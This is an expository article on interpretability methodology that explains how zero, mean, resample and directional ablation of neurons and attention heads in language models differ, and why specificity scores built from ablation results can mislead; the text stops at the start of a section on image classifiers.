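# Trigger specificity and output specificity of neurons and directions under ablation

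## What a neuron responds to, what it writes, and what ablation removes

Researchers use ablation to find out what individual parts of a language model do. They remove a part and check what the model gets wrong without it. If removing one unit makes the model fail at French but not at English, they would naturally conclude that the unit is "for" French.

That conclusion combines two claims, that the unit is active only on French text and that the signal it sends onward serves only French. A unit can be active only on French text and still send a signal that the network also uses in German, computer code and poetry, where other units supply it. Some ablation experiments cannot detect this. Explaining why takes a short piece of algebra and a few facts about the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

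### The residual stream and the neuron

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. The model keeps one running vector for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. The stream starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, computes something, and writes the result by adding it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its opposite.

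Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions through heads that read the stream at one token and write to it at a later one. MLP layers consist of neurons, usually thousands per layer, and process each position separately.

An MLP neuron has weights on its input side and a single weight vector on its output side. In older designs the input side is one vector, and the neuron's activation depends on the dot product of that vector with the stream. Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation of the common variety as

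a(x) = Swish(w_gate · n) × (w_in · n)

Here x is the text up to the current token, n is the stream vector after a rescaling step, and Swish is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and roughly equal to its input for large positive ones. The neuron then adds a(x)w to the stream, where w is its output vector, the *write direction*. The vector w is the same for every input, and only a(x) changes. In a gated neuron, a(x) can be strongly negative, so one neuron may add w in some contexts and subtract it in others.

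After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next. If we ignore the final rescaling, the neuron directly adds a(x)(u · w) to the logit of a token whose unembedding vector is u. The neuron may also affect the logit indirectly, since every later layer can read what the neuron wrote and write something else in response.

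Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one. Since a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, most write directions must overlap with others to some degree, whatever the model has learned.

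### Two kinds of specificity

*Trigger specificity* depends only on the function a(x), not on the write direction. The narrower the class of inputs on which a(x) is clearly away from zero, the more specific the trigger. An experimenter can estimate it by running the model over a large body of text and noting where the neuron fires.

*Output specificity* describes how w relates to the rest of the network, and it has two senses. It can mean that few other components write along w (few writers), or that few later computations respond to what lies along w (few readers). An output can be specific in one sense and not the other. A hundred neurons might write along a direction that raises the logit of a single token, so the direction has many writers but hardly any reader except one row of the unembedding. Or a single neuron might write a signal that dozens of later attention heads read.

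These are working definitions. Researchers study the two sides of a neuron separately, but the literature appears to have no agreed pair of terms for the distinction. The definitions also apply to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions. Like a neuron, each SAE feature has an activation and a vector that it contributes.

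A neuron's trigger is a limited guide to its output. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. What they call enrichment neurons write more of the direction they detect, depletion neurons write its opposite, and others write something unrelated to either of their input vectors. So a neuron that fires when the model is about to predict the word "review" may strengthen that prediction, weaken it or do something else, and the texts on which it fires would look much the same in each case. Enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion.

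Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weight vectors of individual neurons into "channels", each corresponding to a small set of related tokens. Different texts activate different input channels, but all the output channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. They removed single channels from output vectors and had the model decode what was left. Tokens belonging to the removed channel became 87 to 90% less frequent, whereas removing a different channel of the same neuron raised their frequency by 14 to 24% on average, with a wide spread. A neuron's output can thus combine several fairly separate effects, all scaled by the same activation. Even a neuron with a narrow trigger produces all of these effects when it fires, and ablating it removes them all.

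Counting readers is harder than counting writers, because a list of later components whose input weights have a large dot product with w includes many that never matter on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows this kind of misleading connection in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output token points at "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. It is a by-product of squeezing many connections through a small residual stream. The researchers rewrote the model as a network of such direct connections and found that deleting the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the model's prediction error). Genuine sharing also exists. *Talking Heads* traces a mechanism that two language models use in one task to inhibit selected items in a context, and finds the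 same mechanism across many tasks that involve retrieving something from context. The mechanism runs through small subspaces of the residual stream that some components write and later layers read.

Either kind of trigger can go with either kind of output. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Specific output | Shared output |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Fires only in chess notation and writes a vector that raises only chess moves | Fires only in chess notation and writes a vector that raises the line break, as many other neurons do elsewhere |
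| **Broad trigger** | Fires in half of all text and writes a vector that lowers one rare token | Fires on most tokens and writes along a direction that most later layers read |

Readers are most likely to misinterpret the chess neuron that writes a line-break signal. It activates only on text about chess, so ablating it affects only that text. But the direction it writes is unrelated to chess, and anyone who ablates it as "the chess direction" will disrupt line breaks in all kinds of text. Readers may make the opposite mistake with the neuron that lowers the probability of one rare token, because it looks general-purpose but has only that small effect.

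### Four ways to ablate

Neuron ablation replaces a(x) with some other value c and leaves the rest of the model alone. The stream at that position then changes by

(c − a(x))w

and the methods differ only in c. Directional ablation works on the stream itself. It takes a vector v of length one and removes whatever the stream vector h contains along v, whichever components put it there.

| Method | What the experimenter does | Change in the stream |
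|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replaces a(x) with 0 | −a(x)w |
| Mean ablation | Replaces a(x) with ā, its average over a dataset | (ā − a(x))w |
| Resample ablation | Replaces a(x) with a(x′), its value on another input x′ | (a(x′) − a(x))w |
| Directional ablation | Replaces h with h − (v · h)v | −(v · h)v |

It helps to see how the last row relates to the first. Let v point along w, and split the stream just after the neuron's layer into the neuron's own contribution and a remainder r, so that h = a(x)w + r. Then

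−(v · h)v = −a(x)w − (v · r)v

The first term on the right is what zero ablation removes. The second is what the embedding and all other components have written along the same direction. If nothing else writes along w, zero ablation and directional ablation have the same effect at this point in the network. Otherwise, the difference between their effects measures how much the neuron shares the direction with other writers. Experimenters often apply directional ablation after every layer, which also removes later contributions.

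Avrahamy and colleagues use the same projection formula for their channels, but they apply it to the weight vector of one neuron. This stops that neuron from writing along v, while other components can still do so. Like neuron ablation, the procedure directly changes the output of only one neuron.

In a popular variant of resample ablation, called counterfactual ablation or activation patching, the experimenter chooses x′ instead of drawing it at random. The chosen x′ is a copy of x with one thing changed, such as a name or the order of the answer options. This tests only what differs between the two inputs. If a neuron fires on French and both inputs are in French, the replacement value may be almost the same as the original, in which case the test won't detect the neuron's effect.

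*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the neuron carried about this particular input. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat x as some other input or puts it in a state that no training example produced. Only the harm from deletion is evidence of what the component was for. As a remedy, the paper proposes a fifth method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant c that gives the ablated model the lowest loss. No replacement that ignores x can do less damage, because the loss under random replacements is an average of the losses under the individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

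### Why a silent neuron can do no harm

If a neuron's activation is exactly zero at every position of a text, zero ablation replaces 0 with 0 and changes the residual stream by (0 − 0)w = 0. Every later layer receives the same input and returns the same output, so the logits are identical.

This argument does not depend on w. Even if a thousand other neurons write along the same direction and every later layer reads it, the ablated model will behave identically on that text. The argument also covers groups of neurons. Those in the group's lowest layer are silent, so removing them changes nothing. Those in the next layer therefore receive their usual input and stay silent too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

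If an experimenter zero-ablates a neuron with a narrow trigger and finds unrelated tasks unharmed, this confirms that the trigger is narrow. The result would have been the same for any write direction, so it is no evidence that the output is specific.

Unrelated behaviour can still suffer, but only when one of the assumptions fails. The assumption of exact silence is hard to meet. The older activation function ReLU returns exactly zero for negative inputs, but Swish returns about −0.03 at −5 and reaches a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.3. A gated neuron then multiplies this value by w_in · n, which can be large. Researchers often treat Swish and the similar GeLU as equivalent to ReLU, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this is clearly wrong. When the leftover activation a(x) is small, removing it shifts any given output by roughly −a(x)(g · w), where g is the gradient of that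 output with respect to the stream. Output specificity matters here because a direction has a large g · w for many outputs when many later components that read from it are sensitive to it. The shift is also proportional to a(x).

The effect of ablation also depends on the replacement value. Mean ablation writes āw into every context in which the neuron would have been silent, so a faint version of the neuron's signal reaches every component that reads it. How faint depends on the dataset used for the average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) averages over altered prompts from the task under study, while *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses the final tokens of grammatical sentences. If a neuron fires on half of the chosen dataset, its mean is half its firing strength, and mean ablation writes the signal at that strength into all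 unrelated text. Resample ablation with random partners usually writes nothing where the neuron would have been silent, but it occasionally writes the signal at full strength into an unrelated text.

Attention creates another problem because it lets ablation change predictions at tokens where the neuron is silent. For example, a neuron might fire on "Dear" at the start of a letter, and an attention head might carry its output to the closing line, where the model chooses between "Sincerely" and "Cheers". The neuron is silent at the closing line, but zero ablation still changes the prediction there because it changed the residual stream several hundred tokens earlier. A prediction is sure to be unaffected only if the neuron is also silent at every earlier position in the same text. Ablation in one text does not affect predictions in another. An experimenter who sorts *tokens* into on-trigger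 and off-trigger will therefore count the damaged sign-off as a side effect, while one who sorts whole texts will count it as part of the neuron's function.

Directional ablation can change the model's activations even when the neuron that led the experimenter to v is inactive. The change, −(v · h)v, is non-zero whenever h has a component along v, whichever part of the model wrote it.

When the text does contain the trigger, a small drop after ablation can still be misleading. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examines ablations in language models during factual recall. Later layers compensated for the ablated component, and at middle layers this restored about 70% of the lost logit. A component can therefore write something the model normally relies on and still look unimportant when removed. This compensation does not occur on text where the neuron was silent, because no output was lost.

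### A worked example

In this example, neuron A has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and exactly 0 on the rest, so its mean activation is 0.1. Its write direction, w, has length one. Two other neurons write along w in other contexts: B adds 6 on 10% of tokens and C adds 4 on 5%. No two of the three fire on the same token, and nothing else writes along w. In 1,000 tokens of typical text, A fires on 10, B on 100 and C on 50, and the residual stream has no component along w on the other 840.

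The table shows the change in the stream along w at one token of each type. The last column sums the absolute changes over the 990 tokens on which A is inactive.

| Method | A's trigger | B's contexts | C's contexts | Other tokens | Total off the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | −9.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 99 |
| Resample | −10 in 99% of draws, otherwise 0 | +10 in 1% of draws, otherwise 0 | +10 in 1% of draws, otherwise 0 | +10 in 1% of draws, otherwise 0 | 99 on average |
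| Directional | −10 | −6 | −4 | 0 | 800 |

To see how these changes affect predictions, suppose that a token's unembedding vector has a dot product of 0.5 with w, and ignore every other route to its logit. On A's trigger, zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, which cuts the token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 150. In B's contexts, zero ablation has no effect, but directional ablation lowers the logit by 3 and the odds by a factor of about 20, even though B is not ablated and A did not contribute to the prediction. Mean ablation raises the logit there by 0.05, a 5% change in the odds that hardly any test would detect.

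Under mean ablation, the total change on the trigger is 10 × 9.9 = 99, the same as the total change off it. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, so for a neuron like A, mean ablation must raise activations on silent tokens by as much in total as it lowers them on firing tokens. It is still fairly gentle because the increase is spread over many silent tokens, each of which changes only slightly.

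Resample ablation makes the same average change as mean ablation but concentrates it in a few tokens. If the experimenter draws a separate replacement for each token, a text of 200 tokens without the trigger has an 87% chance of at least one false firing at full strength. Each false firing multiplies the odds of the affected token by about 150. Averaged over all tokens, the squared change is twice as large as under mean ablation. This holds for any neuron, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. Because later layers are non-linear, they may respond strongly to a single change of 10 but hardly at all to a hundred changes of 0.1.

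If the mean instead comes from a dataset where half the tokens carry the trigger, it is 5, and mean ablation adds 5 along w on each of the 990 silent tokens, for a total of 4,950. That is six times the disturbance from deleting the whole direction. An experimenter who saw the resulting damage might conclude that A is important for general text, when A does nothing there.

### What comparisons of the methods have found

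The formulas predict that zero and mean ablation should agree when a unit's average activation is close to zero, because the two differ by exactly āw. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* supports this by correlating the accuracy drops from the two methods in several models, for units that respond to grammatical sentences. The correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose mean activations are tiny. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose units often have means well away from zero.

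Li and Subramani made a similar check on sets of components that matter for six tasks in five models. The correlation between the two methods was 0.97 for sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For sets of single MLP neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons, and it rose to 0.97 or more when they kept only neurons that recurred in at least three quarters of a task's examples. The methods agree well overall but could still disagree in individual cases.

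Studies disagree on whether zero ablation or mean ablation is harsher. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual argument against zero ablation, which is that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can push later, relevant components into states that don't normally occur. In its experiments, a pruned model had to keep more of its components under zero ablation to perform well. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results on neurons of reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and used zero ablation instead.

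The conflict probably arises because zero is a normal output for some components and an unusual one for others. An attention head writes something at nearly every token, so the rest of the model rarely receives a zero from it, whereas a neuron that is silent 99% of the time usually outputs zero. Li and Janson measured components that are always active, the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must identify which of two people received something. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. They attribute the rest to spoofing, so on their account most of the damage that the older methods measured on those components was caused by the replacement value. Applying these percentages to sparse MLP neurons would be rash, because zero is a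 much better stand-in for the absence of a signal in those neurons.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared ways of ablating randomly chosen neurons inside attention layers, including their own method, peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value (zero for neuron A above). With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% under peak ablation, 50% under mean ablation and 48% under zero ablation. Resampling from random or generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable, and resampling was somewhat worse. Most of the neurons they looked at have activations centred on zero, so the algebra predicts similar results for zero and mean ablation. The larger drop under resampling is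 also consistent with the algebra, because each replacement makes a larger change on average and thousands of values drawn at once are inconsistent with one another.

The choice of ablation method can also determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether sets of connections extracted from one range of inputs work better on that range than sets extracted from other ranges. Under resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. Under zero ablation, the advantage disappeared, but this is weak evidence because zeroing 71 to 95% of a model's connections left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the sets kept between 14% and 68% accuracy, and the advantage was not significant in any model. The researchers attribute the original effect to the resampled values rather than to real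 specialisation.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses counterfactual ablation in its main analysis to test whether the neurons for one domain of tasks matter less for other domains. Repeating the analysis with zero and mean ablation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same modular pattern.

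## How specificity is measured: ratios, gaps and controls

An ablation experiment gives one number for each behaviour tested. The change in the behaviour under study is the target effect, and changes in the others are off-target effects. Many experimenters also ablate randomly chosen components to see how much damage removing any comparable component would do. They then combine these numbers into a single specificity score. The formulas differ between papers, so a component can look highly specific under one formula and ordinary under another.

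### Three formulas

Zhou (2026) in *FearCaut-Qwen* looks for the neurons that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to recognise emotions in photographs. The model classifies each photograph as happiness, sadness, fear or neutral. Recall for a class is the share of its photographs that the model labels correctly. Zhou ablates the neurons chosen for one class and computes a target-specificity index, which is the change in that class's recall divided by the average change in recall for the other three classes.

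*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) measures specificity as a difference rather than a ratio. The score is the damage to the target family of questions minus the damage to the most affected other family. The short questions come from six families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, factual recall. Quirke sets the output of chosen attention heads to zero at every token in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measures damage as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

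In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compares ablating selected attention heads with ablating random ones. Xu selects heads by what they attend to during a task, using three models of about a billion active parameters (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE). Xu replaces the heads' outputs with average values and records the change in accuracy, then repeats this with ten random sets of equally many heads from the same layers.

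| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target-specificity index | Size of target effect ÷ mean size of off-target effects | Did the target change more than the other behaviours did on average? |
| Specificity gap | Target effect − largest off-target effect | Did the target suffer more than every other behaviour tested? |
| Random-control ratio | Size of target effect ÷ size of the mean effect of random sets on the target | Do these components matter more for the target than similar ones picked at random? |

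An average can hide one badly damaged behaviour. Suppose an ablation reduces the target behaviour by 0.20 and three other behaviours by 0.18, 0 and 0. The average off-target effect is 0.06, so the index is 3.3, which seems specific. But the gap between the target effect and the largest off-target effect is only 0.02. The gap has a drawback too, because measurements are noisy and the largest of ten noisy values tends to exceed the largest of three. The gap therefore tends to shrink as the experimenter tests more behaviours, even if the ablation affects none of them.

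The index uses absolute changes, so an improvement in another class counts as a side effect. The gap, however, uses signed damage, so an ablation that greatly improved another family would not lower the gap.

Both scores cover only the behaviours tested. In Zhou's experiment, the off-target behaviours are three other answers to the same question, so a high index doesn't show whether the model can still read a street sign or count the people in the picture.

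### The same heads under a gap and a ratio

For each model and family, Quirke selects the five heads with the largest individual gaps and ablates them together. The table shows four of the eighteen results. The ratio in the last column is calculated from the two damage columns and is not Quirke's score.

| Model and target family | Damage to target | Largest damage elsewhere | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
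| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 1.7 |
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | 39 |
| Llama, facts | 0.271 | −0.007 | 0.278 | −39 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | 1.0 |

The first two rows are easier to interpret as probabilities. A drop of 1.206 in log-probability multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 0.30, and a drop of 0.721 multiplies it by 0.49. Without the dates heads, the model typically loses 70% of its probability on the correct date and about half of its probability on the correct answers in some other family. Removing the digits heads lowers the probability of the correct answer by 42% on digits and by about 1% in the most affected other family. Most people would call only the digits heads specific. The ratios of 1.7 and 39 clearly distinguish the two sets, but the gaps of 0.485 and 0.531 hardly do.

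But the ratio of 39 is sensitive to small changes in its denominator. If the largest damage elsewhere had been 0.028 instead of 0.014, the ratio would have halved, while the gap would have fallen only from 0.531 to 0.517. Each family has 25 questions, so that change could come from one question on which the correct answer lost another 0.35 in log-probability. In the facts row, the ratio is meaningless because every other family improved slightly when the heads were removed, which makes the denominator negative. The ratio there is −39, the digits ratio with its sign reversed. The gap of 0.278 is still easy to interpret.

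Quirke classes 13 of the 18 sets as cleanly selective, two as selective with broader damage, and three as not selective. The Llama dates heads are in the clean group. Mistral's digits heads have a higher ratio than the Llama dates heads (2.3, from damage of 0.543 on the target and 0.240 elsewhere), but they are in the broader-damage group. No single cut-off on the gap or the ratio reproduces these labels, so the two damage columns are more informative than the labels.

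The ratio also depends on how damage is measured. In a separate check, Quirke let the models write out their answers and counted how many went from right to wrong. Ablating Llama's digits heads did this to 7.5% of the digits answers and 2.5% of the answers in the worst-hit other family, a ratio of 3, compared with 39 by log-probability. In Qwen, ablating the five selected heads did seven times as much damage to arithmetic as to any other family by log-probability. But when the models wrote out their answers, ablating the leading head, which accounts for most of that damage, turned 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and 10.0% of the answers in another family from right to wrong, so the damage was no longer specific to arithmetic.

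### Why beating random components is not enough

A random control shows how much ablating comparable, randomly chosen components damages the target behaviour. If the experimenter measures only the target behaviour, the comparison doesn't show whether an ablation also damages other behaviours. Ablating a component that the model needs for everything will damage the target far more than ablating random components, even though the component isn't specific to the target.

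The Mistral arithmetic heads are probably an example. Of the five, ablating only the one in the lowest layer lowers arithmetic performance by 0.877, while ablating any one of the other four lowers it by between 0.025 and 0.086. Ablating the lowest-layer head also lowers performance on at least one other family by 0.876, so its large effect on arithmetic would be misleading if arithmetic were the only family tested.

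Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, makes both comparisons on the same heads in GPT-2 small. In the target task, copying, the prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang ranks all 144 heads by their effect on half of the examples, then measures the top five on the other half. The top heads in any ranking are there partly by chance, and measuring them on new examples removes that advantage.

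On the fresh examples, ablating one of the five chosen heads lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The random-control ratio is therefore about 14 (0.412 / 0.029). None of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of five heads matched the chosen set.

The same heads also matter for addition problems, where ablating one reduces performance by 0.273 on average. The target effect is therefore only 1.5 times the off-target effect. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, Huang also calculates the gap between the copying and addition effects for random sets of heads. The chosen heads have a gap of 0.139, which falls within the range of the middle 90% of random sets (−0.130 to 0.163). About 8% of random sets have a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to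 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The heads clearly contribute to copying in GPT-2 small, but there is little evidence that their contribution is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

Xu finds larger effects in OLMoE. Ablating eight heads that attend mainly to the preceding token lowers accuracy by 57.6 percentage points at continuing sequences such as the days of the week, by 37.6 points at recalling which of two people lives in which city, and by 6.0 points at completing a range of years with a later year. Each drop is larger than the one from ablating the heads picked for that task. On a fourth task, identifying who received an object, the same ablation raises accuracy by 26 points. A researcher who tested only the sequence task, with random heads as the control, could easily have concluded that these heads were specific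 to sequences.

The word "matched" can also mean several things. Zhou uses four kinds of control for neurons:

- Random neurons, equal in number to the chosen ones, show whether the amount of ablation explains the effect.
- Random neurons with the same number in each layer show whether depth explains it.
- Neurons from the same layer with a similar average activation show whether the effect depends only on how much signal the ablation removes.
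- Neurons chosen by rerunning the whole selection on shuffled class labels show what the selection method finds when there is nothing to find.

The shuffled-label control is the most demanding, because a search through many thousands of neurons will always turn up some that look promising.

Strict matching can make important components look ordinary. The five heads that Xu picks for the sequence task in OLMo are all in the lowest layer, where heads process the raw input. Removing them lowers the score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowers it by 57.5 points on average. The ratio is only 1.4 because the whole layer matters, so it doesn't show that the chosen heads are unimportant.

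### How the scores fail

Ratios are unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, as it normally is for neurons with narrow triggers. If every off-target test uses text where the neuron is inactive, zero ablation has no effect on those tests and the specificity ratio is infinite, regardless of what the neuron outputs when active.

Zhou reports a target-specificity index of 27.0 for 256 fear neurons, but the test set is too small to support that precision. It has 70 photographs per class, so the recall drop of 0.129 for fear amounts to nine photographs. The denominator, the drop in the other three classes, amounts to one photograph out of 210. With two, the index would have been 13.5, and with none, undefined. The index of 18.0 for happiness comes from six photographs against one, and the 3.0 for sadness from four against four spread over the other three classes. Zhou also requires a set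 of neurons to lower the target's recall by at least 0.05 and to do more than the best matched control. Losing nine fear photographs and almost none from the other classes is still decent evidence of specificity among these four classes.

Random controls add a further source of error, because their average depends on which components the experimenter draws. Xu's highest finite ratio is 34, for heads in OLMoE that attend to the recipient's name in the task about who received an object. Ablating these heads lowers performance by 18 points, against an average of 0.5 for the ten random sets. The standard deviation across the random sets is 5.1 points, so the standard error of their average is about 1.6. Within one standard error, the ratio could be from about 9 to infinity.

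Heads in OLMo that attend to the giver's name have a ratio of only 4.8 on the same task, although ablating them causes a larger drop, 32 points. The ratio is lower because ablating the random sets causes an average drop of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The drop for the OLMoE heads is 3.4 standard deviations above its random average, and the drop for the OLMo heads is 2.7 above its own. The evidence for the two sets is similar in strength, even though the OLMoE ratio is seven times the OLMo ratio.

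Xu described the ratio for the OLMo heads as essentially infinite when the control was a single random draw of heads. Ablating the randomly drawn heads raised accuracy by 5 points, so the control effect had the opposite sign to the target effect. With ten draws, the ratio fell to 4.8. The difference between the effects of the chosen and random heads changed much less, from 37 points to 25. For the sequence task in Pythia, the ratio was 11 with one draw and 1.8 with ten, because the effects of random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

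The target effect can also have an unexpected sign. When Xu removed the five heads that seemed to handle the city task in Pythia, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. The five heads interfere with the task. Removing any one of them improves accuracy, and four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text. A formula that uses absolute values gives a ratio of 4.9, which could be mistaken for good evidence that the heads support the task.

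For the task of completing a range of years, ablating the selected heads in Pythia lowered accuracy by 69 points, while all ten random sets left it unchanged to within rounding. The controls therefore have no spread, and Xu calls this ratio infinite as well. The contrast is real and very large, but accuracy is a blunt measure here. Pythia answers 99.6% of these prompts correctly before ablation, and the correct answer can lose a lot of probability and still come first. In OLMo, ablating the heads selected for this task reduced the average margin between right and wrong years by 1.98 logits, from about 5.0, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The random sets in Pythia may therefore have had effects that did not change accuracy.

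Accuracy is even less useful at the bottom of its scale. GPT-2 small gets 0.0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. With addition as the off-target test, ablating the copying heads would therefore appear to have no side effects when measured by accuracy, even though log-probability falls by 0.273. However, log-probability does not make the two tasks fully comparable. Before any ablation, the model gives the right word in the copying task a typical probability of 44%, and the right sum less than 0.1%. Whether an equal drop in log-probability means the same thing at both levels is a matter of judgement, and it affects gaps as well as ratios.

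All of this assumes that the experimenter removed the intended component. An attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each produces a vector of 64 numbers at each position. The layer joins these vectors into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is

W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is the vector from head 1 and W₁ is the part of the matrix that applies to it. To ablate head 1, the experimenter must set z₁ to zero before the multiplication, which removes W₁z₁ and nothing else. Huang found existing code that set 64 entries of the *output* to zero instead. Each of those entries is a sum over all 12 heads, so the code removed a small part of every head and left most of head 1 in place.

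Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the effects measured in the two ways was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001. Scores from the faulty version would describe arbitrary slices of the layer's output, and better controls would not reveal the mistake. Huang's remedy is an automated test that confirms the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output matrix.

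### A ratio of 6.6 from small changes

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied words with several meanings, such as "bank". They looked for sense-selective neurons, which respond differently to the two senses of a word, and sense-blind neurons, which respond about equally to both. For 53 ambiguous words, they mean-ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 at the word's position. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, on sentences that use each sense. Their specificity score is the absolute difference between the two changes.

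| Neurons ablated | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |

The paper reports that ablating sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. That figure matches the average of the two selective scores, 1.59, divided by the sense-blind score, 0.24. The separate ratios are about 2.8 for sense A and 10.5 for sense B, so 6.6 describes neither group well. Dividing the same average by the random group's score instead gives 5.0.

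Ablating the sense-A neurons raised perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.55, but ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64. The sense-A effect is therefore no larger in size than the effect of removing arbitrary neurons. The evidence for the sense-B neurons looks much stronger, because ablating them changed perplexity on sense-B sentences by 2.62, about four times the largest change in either control group, and hardly affected sense A. The table gives no confidence intervals or starting perplexities, so it is hard to judge how much even a change of 2.62 matters.

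Results for single words are based on even smaller numbers. For "match", Ait Hou and Hwa report that selective ablation is 5.5 times as targeted as sense-blind ablation, but the sense-blind score in that comparison is 0.010. Ablating selective neurons also shifted the model's whole output distribution three to five times as much as ablating the control groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 and 13 billion.

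### What a sound report gives

A report should give the target effect and each off-target effect separately, with their signs and the model's performance before ablation, because readers can calculate any of these scores from the raw effects but cannot recover the effects from a score. An average or a maximum can accompany the individual results. The measure should be able to rise or fall on every task, which usually means reporting log-probability or a logit margin as well as accuracy.

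The off-target behaviours should include close neighbours of the target as well as unrelated ones. For a neuron with a narrow trigger, some tests must use text on which it fires, for example by checking predictions about other topics in the same passage. An experimenter can also measure side effects without choosing tasks in advance. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) zeroes SAE features one at a time and measures how far the model's entire next-token distribution shifts. This can reveal effects nobody thought to test for, although Elimadi applies it only to prompts from the task under study. Elimadi uses the measure to compare two versions of GPT-2, and the direction of the difference reverses in one of three SAE training runs. Experimenters who use SAE features should therefore repeat the analysis with more than one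 autoencoder.

Confidence intervals should reflect both the choice of examples and the choice of random components. If the interval for the off-target effect includes zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and it is safer to report the difference between the two effects. At least one control should use different components, and another should test a different behaviour. Huang's comparison combines the two by testing whether random heads show an equally large gap between tasks. It needs only the effect of every head on both tasks, and those 144 pairs of numbers can be resampled without running the model again.

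## Class-selective units in image and audio classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture one label, or class, from a fixed list, so the other classes make up a complete list of its off-target behaviours. By 2017, researchers had found many units in these networks with recognisable triggers, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the networks depended on such units. They scored how selective each unit was, ablated the unit and measured how much worse the network became.

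Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A unit in a convolutional network applies one small filter at every position in the image, which gives a grid of activations. Ablating the unit fixes the whole grid at one value, usually zero.

### The class selectivity index

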